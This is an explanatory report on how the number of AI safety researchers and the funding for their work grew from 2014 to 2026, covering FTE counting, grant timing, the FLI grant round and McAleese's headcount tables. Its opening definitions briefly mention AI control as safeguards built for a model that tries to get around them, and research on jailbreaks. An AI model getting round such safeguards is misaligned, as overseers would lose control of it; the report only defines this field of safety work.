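# The number of AI safety researchers and the funding for their work, 2014 to 2026

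## What the counts of people, money and belief measure

AI safety is work meant to reduce severe risks from advanced artificial intelligence (AI), such as a very capable system acting on goals its developers never intended, or someone using one to carry out a devastating attack. The field is still small. Stephen McAleese, who has surveyed it twice, estimated in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) that its technical side had the equivalent of about 600 full-time workers. It now has substantial funding. Its largest philanthropic funder, Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until November 2025), expected in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) to commit over $1 billion that year.

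The number of AI safety researchers and the funding for their work are both many times what they were in the mid-2010s. These totals alone can't show whether researchers came because there was money to hire them or because they had come to think the risk was serious. One reason is that each total depends heavily on who and what the person counting includes.

### Who does the work and who pays for it

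Technical AI safety research is machine learning, engineering, mathematical or conceptual research on making AI systems safe. Its core is alignment research, which tries to make a system's goals match what its developers intend. Some researchers study which of a trained model's internal calculations produce a given answer (interpretability). Others write tests of whether a model can do something dangerous (evaluations, or "evals"), or design safeguards meant to hold even if a model tries to get around them (AI control). A few work on the theory of idealised agents.

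Non-technical AI safety work covers governance, policy, advocacy and field-building, which means recruiting and training newcomers. The boundary between this and technical work is unclear. McAleese counts 50 technical and 25 non-technical workers at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body. He counts MATS as technical, although it is a programme that trains new researchers. Coefficient Giving reports a single sum for technical research, security and field-building, so dividing that sum by McAleese's headcount would not give the cost of a researcher.

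Estimates also differ in what they count as AI safety. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, published an early estimate as a guest post in 2017. *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* covered only organisations explicitly working to reduce existential risk from machine superintelligence. It left out computer scientists who studied the verification or transparency of software for other reasons, even where their results might be useful. McAleese's list is broader and includes several AI security companies and research on jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's rules).

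Four kinds of institution pay for AI safety research. Foundations and wealthy donors make grants, AI companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI employ safety teams, governments run institutes and fund research, and universities support professors and students. Eurostat (2026), the European Union's statistical office, uses much the same four sectors for research of every kind: business, government, higher education and private non-profits. It also distinguishes the sector that performs research from the source of the money. This is useful here because a safety group may be based at a university while a foundation pays its students. Lists of grants include that group's outside funding but omit company payrolls.

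### Counting people

A headcount is a number of people, while a full-time equivalent (FTE) is an amount of work equal to one person's full working time. The *Frascati Manual 2015*, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) handbook of standard definitions that national statistical offices follow, defines the FTE as the hours a person actually spends on research over a period, usually a year, divided by the hours conventionally worked in that period. Two researchers who each spend half their time on research make one FTE, and no person can exceed one, however many posts they hold.

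The manual recommends collecting both figures, because counting only people whose main job is research misses a good deal of effort, while counting everyone who spends any time on research overstates it.

An invented research group, split between a university and an AI company, shows how much this matters. Four researchers work on safety full time. Three professors spend one day a week on it. Five doctoral students spend three days a week on it and the rest on teaching and coursework. Eight company engineers mostly build products but spend 15 per cent of their time testing models for safety problems.

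| Who counts as a member | Headcount | FTEs |
|---|---|---|
| Full-time staff only | 4 | 4.0 |
| Also the part-time professors | 7 | 4.6 |
| Also the doctoral students | 12 | 7.6 |
| Also the engineers | 20 | 8.8 |

Nobody has joined or left, yet the group has anything from 4 to 20 members. The FTE figure is steadier, though it still more than doubles. If one survey leaves students out and the next, three years later, includes them, the headcount rises from 7 to 12, an apparent growth of 71 per cent that comes entirely from the change of rule. (The OECD's own rule is to count doctoral students who do research as researchers.)

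If ten more engineers each helped for about a week a year, the headcount would rise to 30 but the FTE figure would barely change. To avoid this, the OECD advises leaving people out of both totals if they spend less than a tenth of the year (about 20 working days) on research.

The counts of AI safety researchers are probably least reliable for company engineers. McAleese looked for teams that work on safety full time, and he acknowledged that large numbers of staff who sometimes do such work could significantly raise the effective total. If a thousand engineers at one company each spent a tenth of their time on safety, they would add 100 FTEs, twice his largest technical figure for a single organisation.

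Counts can also be too high. A researcher with a university post and a part-time job at a non-profit will appear on both staff pages, so adding up the staff of each organisation gives the number of jobs, which can exceed the number of people. FTEs avoid this problem only if someone divides the researcher's time between the two employers. Official statisticians struggle with this too. Eurostat notes that only some countries include external staff in their headcounts.

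McAleese worked from team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published output, without the questionnaires that statistical offices can send out, and then made what he called an intuitive guess for each organisation. An "FTE" in his tables is best read as an outsider's estimate of roughly one full-time post, rather than a record of hours.

### Dating money

Each funding amount needs a date, which can be when the money was committed, paid out or spent. A commitment is money a funder has promised, often over several years. A payout, or disbursement, is money that has left the funder's account. Spending happens when the recipient uses the money on salaries, computing or rent.

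The OECD's *Glossary of statistical terms and concepts of development finance*, written for foreign aid, strictly defines a commitment as a firm written obligation backed by the necessary funds. The donor government records the full amount at once, however long the payments will take. AI safety funders don't have to follow this rule, but the grant totals they announce often also include money to be paid later.

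For example, a funder might pay a $9 million grant in equal instalments over three years, while the recipient spends slowly at first because it has to find people to hire.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committed | $9m | $0 | $0 |
| Paid out | $3m | $3m | $3m |
| Spent | $1m | $3m | $5m |

Every row adds up to $9 million, but someone counting only the first year could correctly report $9 million, $3 million or $1 million.

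The gap between commitments and payouts matters more when grants follow one another. If the funder makes the same grant in each of three years and then stops, its commitments over five years are 9, 9, 9, 0 and 0 (in millions of dollars), while its payouts are 3, 6, 9, 6 and 3. Payouts triple over the first three years while commitments stay flat. Commitments then fall to zero in the fourth year, when researchers on the last grant still have two years of pay left. Anyone who compares commitments with headcount year by year could easily conclude that money has no effect on hiring.

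AI Impacts tried to count money in the year the work was done. For one round of university grants awarded in 2015, it assigned none of the spending to 2015, 37 per cent to 2016, 31 per cent to 2017 and the rest to later years, reasoning that money usually takes months to get through university bureaucracies. Coefficient Giving's headline figures, by contrast, are commitments, and two of its largest recent grants run for two and three years respectively.

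Money can also be counted twice through regranting, in which one fund gives to another that then makes its own grants. If a foundation gives $1 million to a smaller fund and that fund passes on $900,000, a list of both funders' giving shows $1.9 million, although researchers received only $900,000. The *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026), a running list of philanthropic funders, says that some money may appear in more than one row for this reason, but that the overlap does not change the overall picture much. The list also includes Longview Philanthropy, which mainly advises rich donors on where to give, so part of its total is other people's money.

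Even if all spending were assigned to the right year, it would be an imperfect guide to the number of researchers, because the cost of employing one varies so much. AI Impacts pointed out that someone who left a thinly funded non-profit for OpenAI would cost roughly ten times as much in AI Impacts' figures. The field would appear to have grown even though it had the same number of people.

### Measuring belief

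Belief is harder to count than people or dollars. The direct evidence is what researchers say in surveys, open letters and interviews, and these statements mix at least two judgments, one about how dangerous advanced AI could be and one about how soon it will arrive. Someone who thinks the danger is grave but fifty years away may see no reason to change jobs to work on it.

Surveys of machine learning researchers in general measure beliefs among the people the field might recruit. Interviews with people already in the field record why they think they joined, but some will have adopted their colleagues' views after arriving. Showing that a belief led someone to join requires evidence that they held it beforehand.

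Applications to jobs and training programmes are a useful supplement, since applying takes more effort than ticking a box. But they don't measure conviction alone, because people also apply when the pay is good, a programme has advertised widely, or jobs elsewhere have become scarce.

### Four explanations of growth

The growth in the number of researchers has at least four possible explanations, and they predict different sequences of events. McAleese's surveys date from 2022 and 2025, too far apart to show whether a wave of hiring came before or after a wave of grants. Evidence on the order has to come from other sources, such as the dates of grants, the founding of organisations and the number of applicants.

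Funding may drive the number of researchers. A grant creates a post, and the post attracts someone who would otherwise be doing different work. Anything that draws in a researcher from outside the field, whether a grant, a salary or a vacancy, is a pull factor. If funding has this effect, headcount should rise after grants rise and stall after they fall. AI Impacts gave this explanation in 2017, when it credited one foundation's grants with triggering growth in small technical projects and warned of a possible "funding cliff" once they ran out. The stall may come late, because multi-year grants keep paying after new ones stop, and hiring by AI companies could hide it altogether. A steady headcount in the year after grants fall is therefore weak evidence against this view. Several years of continued growth, with no company or government replacing the lost funding, would be much stronger evidence.

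If belief rises first, people enter the field before funding grows. Applicants multiply even when grants are flat, doctoral students switch topics, and some newcomers work for little or nothing. AI Impacts recorded a little of this, noting small new groups in AI strategy whose members mostly drew low salaries or none. Headcount might hardly move for a while, because people need an income and those without a post may never appear in an organisation's staff list. The number of applicants is therefore a better test of whether belief rose first than the number of employees, provided that pay and the supply of posts have not changed much.

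Belief could also drive both money and people, if funders and researchers see the same new systems, become worried, and act at about the same time. There is some direct evidence that funders behave this way. The head of AI safety and biosecurity grantmaking at Coefficient Giving listed a shortened forecast of when transformative AI might arrive as the first reason for giving more, and attributed the change to rapid progress in capabilities and the growth of AI companies' revenue, among other things. The second reason was to prepare the field for a possible wave of new donors. If researchers were reacting to the same news, grants and headcount would rise together even if neither had much effect on the other, so a close correlation would be weak evidence that one causes the other. An event that changes the money but not the belief, such as a major donor going bankrupt for reasons unrelated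 to AI, would give better evidence of whether funding affects headcount.

Finally, the limit may be senior staff. A field's absorptive capacity is how fast it can turn money into productive researchers, which depends on having enough managers, mentors and grantmakers. Where they are scarce, extra money raises pay and grant size faster than headcount. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a review of about three years of writing on hiring in the field, found a good supply of young technical researchers but a shortage of senior ones who could mentor them. Coefficient Giving, a funder, also reports more promising projects than people to work on them, and says its main constraint is its own staff's time.

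A long queue of applicants for each post could mean that too few people are available to supervise newcomers, but it could equally mean that interest has grown faster than funding. If funding is flat, the queue suggests the second explanation. If funding is rising steeply and the queue remains, a shortage of supervisors becomes more plausible. Rising funding per researcher is also ambiguous, because Coefficient Giving has encouraged its grantees to budget for more computing as well as higher salaries, and higher spending on computing doesn't show whether supervisors are scarce.

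A shortage of senior staff is also compatible with any of the other three explanations. Such a shortage would limit how quickly the field can turn money or conviction into working researchers, and it could have started to do so only recently, after years in which the field was short of money instead.

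## 2014 to 2017: the first funding estimates and a field of a few dozen people

In 2014 two organisations did almost all the AI safety work in the world, on a combined $1.75 million. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a research group at Oxford University, studied humanity's long-term prospects. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit, pursued a narrow technical agenda that put little emphasis on deep learning, the method of training many-layered neural networks used in most later AI systems.

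One estimate puts spending on AI safety at $3.28 million in 2015 and $6.56 million in 2016, when more than 50 organisations had programmes explicitly about AI safety. The forecast for 2017 was $10.5 million. The estimate first appeared on the blog of the Centre for Effective Altruism, a non-profit that encourages people to give and work where they can do the most good. AI Impacts republished it as a guest post in February 2017.

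The breakdown by type of work, in millions of dollars, shows where the growth came from. "AI strategy" here means research on how society should prepare for advanced AI.

| | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical research at universities | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.22 | 1.48 |
| Technical research at companies | 0.00 | 0.70 | 1.60 | 2.10 |
| Technical research at non-profits | 0.95 | 1.65 | 1.84 | 2.08 |
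| AI strategy | 0.80 | 0.93 | 1.50 | 2.14 |
| Ethics, outreach and rationality training | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.40 | 1.26 |
| Total | 1.75 | 3.28 | 6.56 | 9.09 |

Spending nearly doubled in 2015 and doubled again in 2016. Companies and technical non-profits (mostly MIRI) each added $0.70 million in 2015, while universities added nothing. In 2016, universities added $1.22 million, more than any other group, and technical non-profits added only $0.19 million.

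The estimate's breakdown for 2017 falls $1.4 million short of the headline forecast, mostly because the headline includes a guess of $1 million for one rationality-training organisation for which the breakdown gives no figure. The author also wrote that strategy budgets grew by about 20 per cent in 2016, but the breakdown implies 61 per cent.

### How the author made the estimate

The estimate covers self-described AI safety projects and others that people in the field pointed out. If an organisation also did other work, the author counted a share of its budget that matched the share of its projects concerning AI safety. For example, an institute with a $1 million budget and three AI safety projects out of ten would add roughly $300,000 to the estimate.

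Estimating company spending required more guesswork. The author asked some of the researchers, and people outside the companies, how much time each researcher spent on safety, and multiplied that time by $300,000 per full-time researcher per year, a loose guess that includes overheads and computing. Dividing the totals by that rate gives about 2.3 full-time-equivalent researchers at companies in 2015 and 5.3 in 2016.

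Changing the assumed $300,000 cost per researcher has a modest effect on the total. At $200,000 per researcher, total spending in 2016 would be about $6.0 million, and at $400,000 about $7.1 million. Either way, the total roughly doubles between 2015 and 2016, because the same cost per researcher applies in both years.

The forecast is much less reliable. Its author called it a very loose guess and had not asked the new research centres how fast they expected to hire. It also left out a centre that the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio was planning and a second round of grants from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a Boston-based non-profit. FLI's first round paid for most of the university spending in the 2016 column.

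### The letter, the gift and the grants

FLI began work in 2014. That same year, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, FHI's director, published *Superintelligence*, a book about the dangers of machines far more capable than people. The AI Impacts guest post dates the field's rapid growth from that book. Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking also drew wider attention to AI safety that year, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety*.

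From 2 to 5 January 2015, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) held its first conference, in Puerto Rico, for AI researchers, industry leaders and specialists in economics, law and ethics (Galef, *January 2015 Newsletter*, 2015). An open letter followed within days, and by 11 January over 70 AI scientists and AI safety researchers had signed it, according to *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) from Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). The early signatories included Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, Tom Dietterich, president of the main association of AI researchers, and all three founders of DeepMind.

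The Future of Life Institute's letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), is mild. Its central demand is that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". It mentions "potential pitfalls" but not extinction or superintelligence, and it recommends more research in fields ranging from computer security to law and economics. More than 11,000 people eventually signed, including some of the best-known researchers in machine learning. A signature shows only that the signer thought such research worthwhile, and someone who expected nothing worse than unreliable software could have signed.

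On 15 January Musk promised FLI $10 million for a research programme, and applications opened a week later. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) described this grant round as the first to explicitly seek out mainstream academic work on AI safety. FLI planned to give out about $6 million of Musk's money in the round, and nearly 300 teams applied. After reading the initial proposals, Open Philanthropy concluded that FLI would have to turn down several promising ones, and eventually added $1,186,000 of its own.

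FLI named 37 winning teams on 1 July. Kumar (2015), in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*, reported that the teams would receive about $7 million over up to three years and that most projects were due to start by September. FLI reserved the remaining $4 million of Musk's gift for whichever areas later looked most promising.

Some of the projects were well outside technical AI safety research. One concerned the economic effects of AI. Another examined how to keep AI weapons under human control, and received $136,000 according to the Oxford Martin School's *Musk aims to save world from evil AI*. About $1.5 million was for a joint Oxford and Cambridge centre that would work on both policy and technical questions. The round therefore added less than the full $7 million to technical research.

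Annual totals also depend on whether money is counted when it is committed or when it is spent. Musk's gift and Open Philanthropy's grant add up to $11.2 million in commitments for 2015, more than three times the estimate of the field's total spending that year. But Musk required FLI to pay out his share of the round at $2 million a year for three years. The estimate's schedule for these grants puts no spending in 2015 and 37 per cent in 2016, which would be about $2.6 million of the full $7 million.

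Those assumptions affect the apparent timing of the growth. If all the teams had started in September 2015 and spent their money evenly over three years, they would have spent about $0.8 million in 2015 and $2.3 million in 2016. If the estimate includes the whole $7 million, total spending would then have grown by about 130 per cent in 2015 and 55 per cent in 2016, rather than by 87 and 100 per cent. University money tends to arrive late, so the published version is probably more accurate, but the annual growth rates are too uncertain to rely on heavily. The rise over the two years, from under $2 million to over $6 million, is much more certain.

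### How many people this paid for

The AI Impacts guest post gives headcounts only for the main technical groups at the end of 2016. MIRI was the largest, with seven research fellows and a budget of $1.75 million, as much as the whole field had spent two years earlier. Google DeepMind probably had three to four full-time equivalents (FTEs), an estimate based on anecdotes about hiring that the company had not confirmed. The post lists 0.5 to 1.5 FTEs for OpenAI and Google Brain, then a separate AI laboratory within Google, which appears to be the figure for each.

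These four groups had between 11 and 14 researchers in total. Most of DeepMind's researchers had joined at the very end of 2016, so they would have cost the company little that year. The estimate nonetheless includes enough company spending to employ 5.3 researchers for the whole year. The guest author may have counted a full year's cost for people who had just arrived, which would make the 2016 total somewhat too high.

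The number of researchers supported by the FLI grants is harder to estimate. The average award was about $190,000, or a little over $60,000 a year for a three-year project, which might pay for a doctoral student or part of a more senior researcher's time. At that rate, the 37 teams could have added perhaps a few dozen part-time or junior researchers, some of them studying law or economics.

The one first-hand recollection is a comment on *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, in which a reader whom McAleese addressed as Daniel guessed that at most 30 people were doing what he would have called research on existential risk from AI in 2015. McAleese, whose dataset implied about 50 FTEs for that year, agreed that his own figure was too high. Daniel's guess is weak evidence, because he made it from memory a decade later and it depends on what he counted as such research. But it is consistent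 with the 2015 spending estimate, which would have paid for 33 researchers at $100,000 each if all the money had gone on researchers.

### When a researcher moves to a company

Several key researchers left non-profits and universities for DeepMind and OpenAI in 2016. The guest author estimated that such moves could raise a researcher's measured cost about tenfold without adding anyone to the field. With company researchers counted at $300,000 each, a tenfold rise implies a cost of about $30,000 before the move.

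Imagine a field of ten such researchers, all at non-profits, in which two then leave for companies.

| | Researchers | Measured spending |
|---|---|---|
| Before anyone moves | 10 | $300,000 |
| Two move and nobody replaces them | 10 | $840,000 |
| Two move and the non-profits replace them | 12 | $900,000 |

If the non-profits leave the two vacancies unfilled, spending rises by 180 per cent and the number of researchers stays the same. If they fill both, spending triples and the number of researchers grows by a fifth. A reader who saw only the right-hand column would badly overestimate the growth in the number of researchers.

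The higher figure might still be meaningful if researchers got much more done at a company because of its computers and their colleagues there. The guest author acknowledged that a researcher might conceivably be ten times more valuable at DeepMind than elsewhere, but gave no evidence for or against this.

The factor of ten is also an extreme case, which applies to people on very small stipends. MIRI's total budget comes to $250,000 per research fellow, so replacing one fellow's share of that budget with a company post would raise measured spending by only a fifth. Losing one fellow would save MIRI less than that share, because it would still have to pay rent and other staff.

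In the breakdown, company spending rose by $0.90 million in 2016, which was 27 per cent of the total increase, so people changing employer in this way could account for at most that share of the growth. Spending everywhere else grew by 92 per cent, from $2.58 million to $4.96 million.

Companies made more of a difference in 2015, when spending grew by 87 per cent with them included and 47 per cent without them. But the guest author attributed that year's company spending to industry researchers beginning to get involved, which would add to the amount of safety research even if nobody changed jobs.

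### Argument before money, and money before many posts

The largest sum of money, Musk's $10 million gift, came after the public argument. Bostrom's book appeared in 2014, and the letter was public by 11 January 2015, four days before the gift. Musk linked the letter to his gift, saying, "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important," and adding that he agreed with them (Siegel, 2015, *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial*). When FLI announced the grants, it also credited the letter with moving him to give.

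He must have been worried about AI before the letter, though. He had spoken publicly about AI in 2014, he attended the Puerto Rico conference, and by 11 January he had signed the letter himself as an adviser to CSER. The letter probably gave him a reason to act then, and some assurance that respected researchers would take the money. FLI had organised the letter and received the gift, so it also had an interest in telling the story as it did.

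Some researchers had also taken a public position before there was a grant to apply for. Russell and Dietterich both signed the open letter by 11 January and later led projects that the round funded. The grant can't explain their interest, though it may well explain why their groups did the work when they did. It is hard to say how typical they were, because FLI counted its nearly 300 applicants only after offering money, and a 2016 survey of machine learning researchers came too late to show what those applicants had believed beforehand.

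The best evidence that money made a difference is Open Philanthropy's account of its own grant. After reading the proposals and sitting in on the panel's final meeting, it concluded that the round would almost certainly not have funded the extra projects without its grant. Some would probably have found funding elsewhere, but it doubted that most would. It also worried that rejection might discourage talented applicants from working on the subject. Open Philanthropy had reason to judge its own grant favorably, but it also published several criticisms of the process. It had found significantly fewer very strong first-round proposals than FLI's information had led it to expect.

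The grant terms seem to have put off some applicants. FLI told finalists that requests for less than $100,000 were more likely to succeed, and it capped the share universities could take for overheads at 15 per cent. Several applicants told Open Philanthropy they were considering withdrawing because the sums were too small for the effort involved. Those applicants stayed, but some others with strong proposals from leading institutions dropped out between rounds. Open Philanthropy suspected that this partly explained why deep learning was under-represented among the winners, although it had not been able to ask those who left.

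For university researchers, the argument came first, then the money, then the work. This sequence fits the rest of the field less well. MIRI's expansion and the first company spending both fall in 2015, but the estimate assigns no FLI grant money to that year. Those groups must have had other sources of money, and the guest author did not trace why they chose that year to expand. Concern about AI could have prompted both the hiring and the grants, as could general excitement about progress in machine learning.

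Hiring was already a constraint in places. The guest author expected new centres, including the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, to spend less in 2017 if they recruited slowly, and thought that non-technical work lagged behind partly because there was no clear way to train people for it. The FLI projects served as a kind of training for technical researchers, who would be free to join the larger centres as the projects ended, if those centres had the money to hire them.

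## 2018 to 2022: rising grants and the first systematic headcount

The yearly spending series that AI Impacts republished ends with a forecast for 2017. Later estimates came from different people, and each covered a single year. The most detailed, 80,000 Hours' *How are resources in effective altruism allocated across issues?* (2021), estimates that work on risks from AI received $40 million in 2019, about four times the 2017 forecast. 80,000 Hours is a non-profit that gives career advice and, like the Centre for Effective Altruism, is part of the effective altruism movement.

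The $40 million covers only effective altruist donors, so it leaves out AI companies' spending on their own safety teams. 80,000 Hours started from Open Philanthropy's grants, which made up about $260 million of the $416 million that the effective altruism movement gave to all causes. It then guessed that other donors interested in the long-term future or in building the movement gave a total of $30 million a year, and divided that sum among causes based on its impressions. It asked readers to treat all the figures as extremely rough.

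In *The Precipice* (2020), a book about threats to humanity's survival, the philosopher Toby Ord estimated that the world spent between $10 million and $50 million on reducing risk from AI in 2020. In the 80,000 Hours article *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe*, Hilton put the 2020 figure at around $50 million. But he also wrote that even $1 billion a year spent on making AI more capable would be around 100 times the spending on reducing its risks, which implies about $10 million, the bottom of Ord's range. None of these estimates is precise enough to show whether funding rose between 2019 and 2020.

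The apparent fourfold rise since 2017 is also partly due to a change of method. The older series tried to count what organisations would spend in the year, including $2.1 million at companies. 80,000 Hours took the yearly average of grants promised from 2017 to 2019, so its 2019 figure includes some money committed in 2017. Spending almost certainly grew, because recipients eventually spend most of what funders promise them, but the two figures can't give a yearly growth rate.

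### Five-year grants in one-year totals

80,000 Hours averaged three years of grants because Open Philanthropy often makes grants lasting three years or more, which makes its yearly totals fluctuate. For example, Open Philanthropy promised $5,555,550 over five years to the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), Stuart Russell's group at the University of California, Berkeley, in August 2016, according to the grant page *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016)*. It renewed the grant for another five years in January 2021, according to *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)*, a page from Good Ventures, a foundation that works with Open Philanthropy. The renewal totaled $11,955,246 after Open Philanthropy updated the amount in April 2024.

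| | 2016 | Each year, 2017–2020 | 2021 | Each year, 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By date of award | $5.6m | $0 | $12.0m | $0 |
| Spread evenly over five years | $1.1m | $1.1m | $2.4m | $2.4m |

CHAI's support roughly doubled in 2021 and then stayed level, if the university drew the money at an even pace.

Averaging over three years only partly solves the problem. In 2019 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre in Washington, opened with a five-year, $55 million grant from Open Philanthropy, according to Timelines Wiki. That grant exceeds 80,000 Hours' figure for all AI funding that year. If 80,000 Hours classed it under AI, it added about $18 million to the three-year average, although CSET would receive only $11 million a year. Little of the money would have paid for technical AI safety research.

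### Informal headcounts

Until late 2022, most published headcounts were single round numbers in an article, a talk or a tweet. McAleese (2022) collected several in *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* before making his own. One came from a Twitter thread by Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, who estimated that there were about 10 AI safety groups with about 10 researchers each. Others came from the news site Vox, a presentation, and a post on LessWrong, a discussion site popular with people in the field. *(Even) More Early-Career EAs Should Try AI Safety Technical Research* gave a range. Leech (2020) made a partial count in *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* by looking at authors on the Alignment Forum, a site for technical alignment research.

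| Year | Estimate | Scope | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | About 30 | Researchers in AI safety groups | Todd |
| 2020 | About 50 | Full-time, technical | Vox |
| 2020 | 37 | Full-time researchers among 94 forum authors | Leech |
| 2021 | Under 100 | Full-time, technical alignment | Presentation |
| 2022 | About 100 | Researchers in AI safety groups | Todd |
| 2022 | About 150 | Full-time, technical | LessWrong post |
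| 2022 | 100 to 200 | Full-time, technical | *(Even) More Early-Career EAs Should Try AI Safety Technical Research* |

Todd's estimates, 30 for 2017 and 100 for 2022, are the only pair from one person using one definition. By these estimates, the field grew by a factor of 3.33 in five years, or about 27 per cent a year. But both are round guesses, and he gave both in 2022, so the first is a recollection. If the true numbers were 40 and 80, the field grew by 15 per cent a year, and if they were 20 and 120, it grew by 43 per cent a year.

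Mixing sources produces much stranger growth rates. Vox's 50 for 2020 and the LessWrong post's 150 for 2022 would imply growth of 73 per cent a year. Using Todd's 100 instead of the post's 150 would imply 41 per cent.

Leech's other counts for 2020 varied widely with the definition used. About 110 AI researchers appeared in a review of the previous year's safety research. A Google group for people interested in AI safety had 400 members, nearly all junior. AI Watch, a public database of people and organisations in the field, listed 778 people, though Leech warned that this included many inactive people and others who worked on different risks.

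He also argued that all such counts left out academics whose work on, say, making AI systems more transparent would help with advanced AI too. To estimate their number, he started from between 84,000 and 103,000 academic computer scientists working on AI and multiplied by the share of their work that might be relevant:

relevant share = (C × CS × SL) + (S × SL)

C is the share of AI research that makes systems more capable, and CS is the part of C that also helps with short-term safety. S is the share directly about short-term safety, and SL is the part of S that also helps with the long-term problem.

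With invented values of 90 per cent for C, 5 per cent for CS, 2 per cent for S and 10 per cent for SL, the relevant share is 0.65 per cent, or 585 of 90,000 people. Leech discounted such work by 80 per cent because the people doing it aren't aiming at the long-term problem, which leaves the equivalent of 117 dedicated researchers. SL is the value people disagree about most, and because it appears in both terms, raising it from 10 to 20 per cent doubles the result to 234. One commenter thought alignment probably needs researchers who focus on it, and guessed that the dedicated groups did about 70 per cent of the valuable work. Another replied that nobody would call animal welfare well staffed just because many academics study animals.

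### McAleese's organisational estimate

McAleese published his own count on 28 September 2022. He defined AI safety as work to reduce existential risk from advanced AI, which excludes work on the safety of self-driving cars and on bias in current systems. He counted engineers and analysts as researchers and gave the total in full-time equivalents (FTEs).

His method was an organisational estimate: he listed organisations, estimated the researchers at each and added them up. He used four kinds of source, which he ranked from most to least reliable:

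1. Web pages that list an organisation's researchers.
2. People who work there, whom he asked.
3. Publications and posts. For DeepMind he counted the different authors of papers tagged as safety research, and for OpenAI he first sorted the papers by hand.
4. LinkedIn's estimates of staff numbers.

McAleese gave each organisation a best estimate, a 95 per cent range and a confidence rating. The technical research table has 22 rows, of which these are the seven largest.

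| Organisation | Estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Other | 80 | 15–150 |
| CHAI | 25 | 5–50 |
| DeepMind | 20 | 5–60 |
| OpenAI | 20 | 5–50 |
| Anthropic | 15 | 5–40 |
| Redwood Research | 12 | 10–20 |
| MIRI | 10 | 5–20 |
| All 22 rows | 277 | 99–558 |

The "other" row holds more than a quarter of the total and has the widest range. McAleese filled it by looking up everyone who had posted on the Alignment Forum over about six months and keeping those who didn't work at an organisation already on his list. They included independent researchers, master's and doctoral students, and people in training programmes such as SERI MATS, now MATS. The count therefore missed any independent researcher or student who didn't post on the forum, and included some people who were still learning.

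His non-technical table totaled 86 people, with a range of 41 to 203. He rounded his estimates to 300 technical and 100 non-technical researchers, or 400 in all, although the unrounded sum is 363. He said the true figures could be higher because he had probably missed some groups.

McAleese's range for the total number of technical AI safety researchers, 99 to 558, comes from adding up the low estimates for every organisation and then the high ones. This range is too wide if the errors at different organisations are unrelated, because he is unlikely to have overestimated every organisation. Treating the errors as independent gives roughly 200 to 375. The wider range makes more sense if the main uncertainty is what counts as AI safety, because a stricter definition would lower the estimates for nearly every organisation.

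State of AI Report (2022), an annual industry review, estimated that 300 safety researchers worked at large AI labs alone, up from under 100 in the previous year's edition. McAleese's estimate for the same year was much lower, with 55 technical researchers at DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic combined, and even the high ends of his ranges for the three labs add up to only 150. Different definitions probably explain the gap. A tripling in one year is also hard to believe without evidence that both editions of the report counted the same kinds of staff.

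### Corrections from readers

McAleese posted his first version publicly, and readers who knew the organisations soon found mistakes. He revised many rows within the same discussion.

| Row | Earlier estimate | Revised estimate |
|---|---|---|
| CHAI, technical | 30 | 25 |
| MIRI, technical | 15 | 10 |
| DeepMind, non-technical | 5 | 10 |
| OpenAI, non-technical | 5 | 10 |
| Epoch AI | 10 | 4 |
| Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence | 10 | 4 |
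| Centre for the Study of Existential Risk | 5 | 3 |
| Stanford Existential Risks Initiative | 10 | Deleted |
| Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative | 5 | Deleted |

The two deleted organisations had no full-time researchers of this kind. The commenter who pointed this out thought the original non-technical total of 93 should be about 42, or about 55 if it included staff at Rethink Priorities and Open Philanthropy, which McAleese had left out. McAleese accepted most of the specific points but kept CSET at 10, although the commenter had heard that well under 10 people there focused on safety. He also made additions elsewhere, so the total fell only from 93 to 86. Even the commenter's higher figure of 55 is more than a third below that, which suggests there was little agreement about who does non-technical AI safety work.

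Another reader noticed that McAleese had counted some Alignment Forum authors twice. Several of the forum's most prominent authors worked at organisations with their own rows, including Paul Christiano at the Alignment Research Center and Eliezer Yudkowsky at MIRI. McAleese responded by checking the authors one by one and arrived at the figure of 80.

These corrections make the final tables more reliable than the first draft, especially for organisations with public staff lists. They could do little to improve the estimates for companies, where few outsiders knew who worked on safety. McAleese rated his confidence as low for Anthropic's row and for the non-technical rows for OpenAI and DeepMind.

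### How the growth model works

McAleese had counted the field only once, so he estimated its past size from each organisation's founding date and 2022 headcount. He assumed that every organisation grew in a straight line from zero researchers in its founding year to its 2022 number, added up the results and fitted an exponential curve to the total. The curve rises by 28 per cent a year from 2000.

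McAleese's table lists DeepMind as founded in 2012 and having 20 safety researchers in 2022, so the model adds two a year. Because this increase is constant, percentage growth falls from 100 per cent between the first and second years to 11 per cent between the ninth and tenth. The total across all organisations grows by more each year only because new organisations keep appearing, so the 28 per cent figure depends mainly on when organisations started and how large they were in 2022.

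The estimates made at the end of 2016 for three of the main technical groups offer a check.

| | Model, 2016 | Estimate at the time | McAleese's 2022 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 10.9 | 7 | 15 |
| DeepMind | 8.0 | 3 to 4 | 20 |
| OpenAI | 0.0 | 0.5 to 1.5 | 20 |
| Total | 18.9 | 10.5 to 12.5 | 55 |

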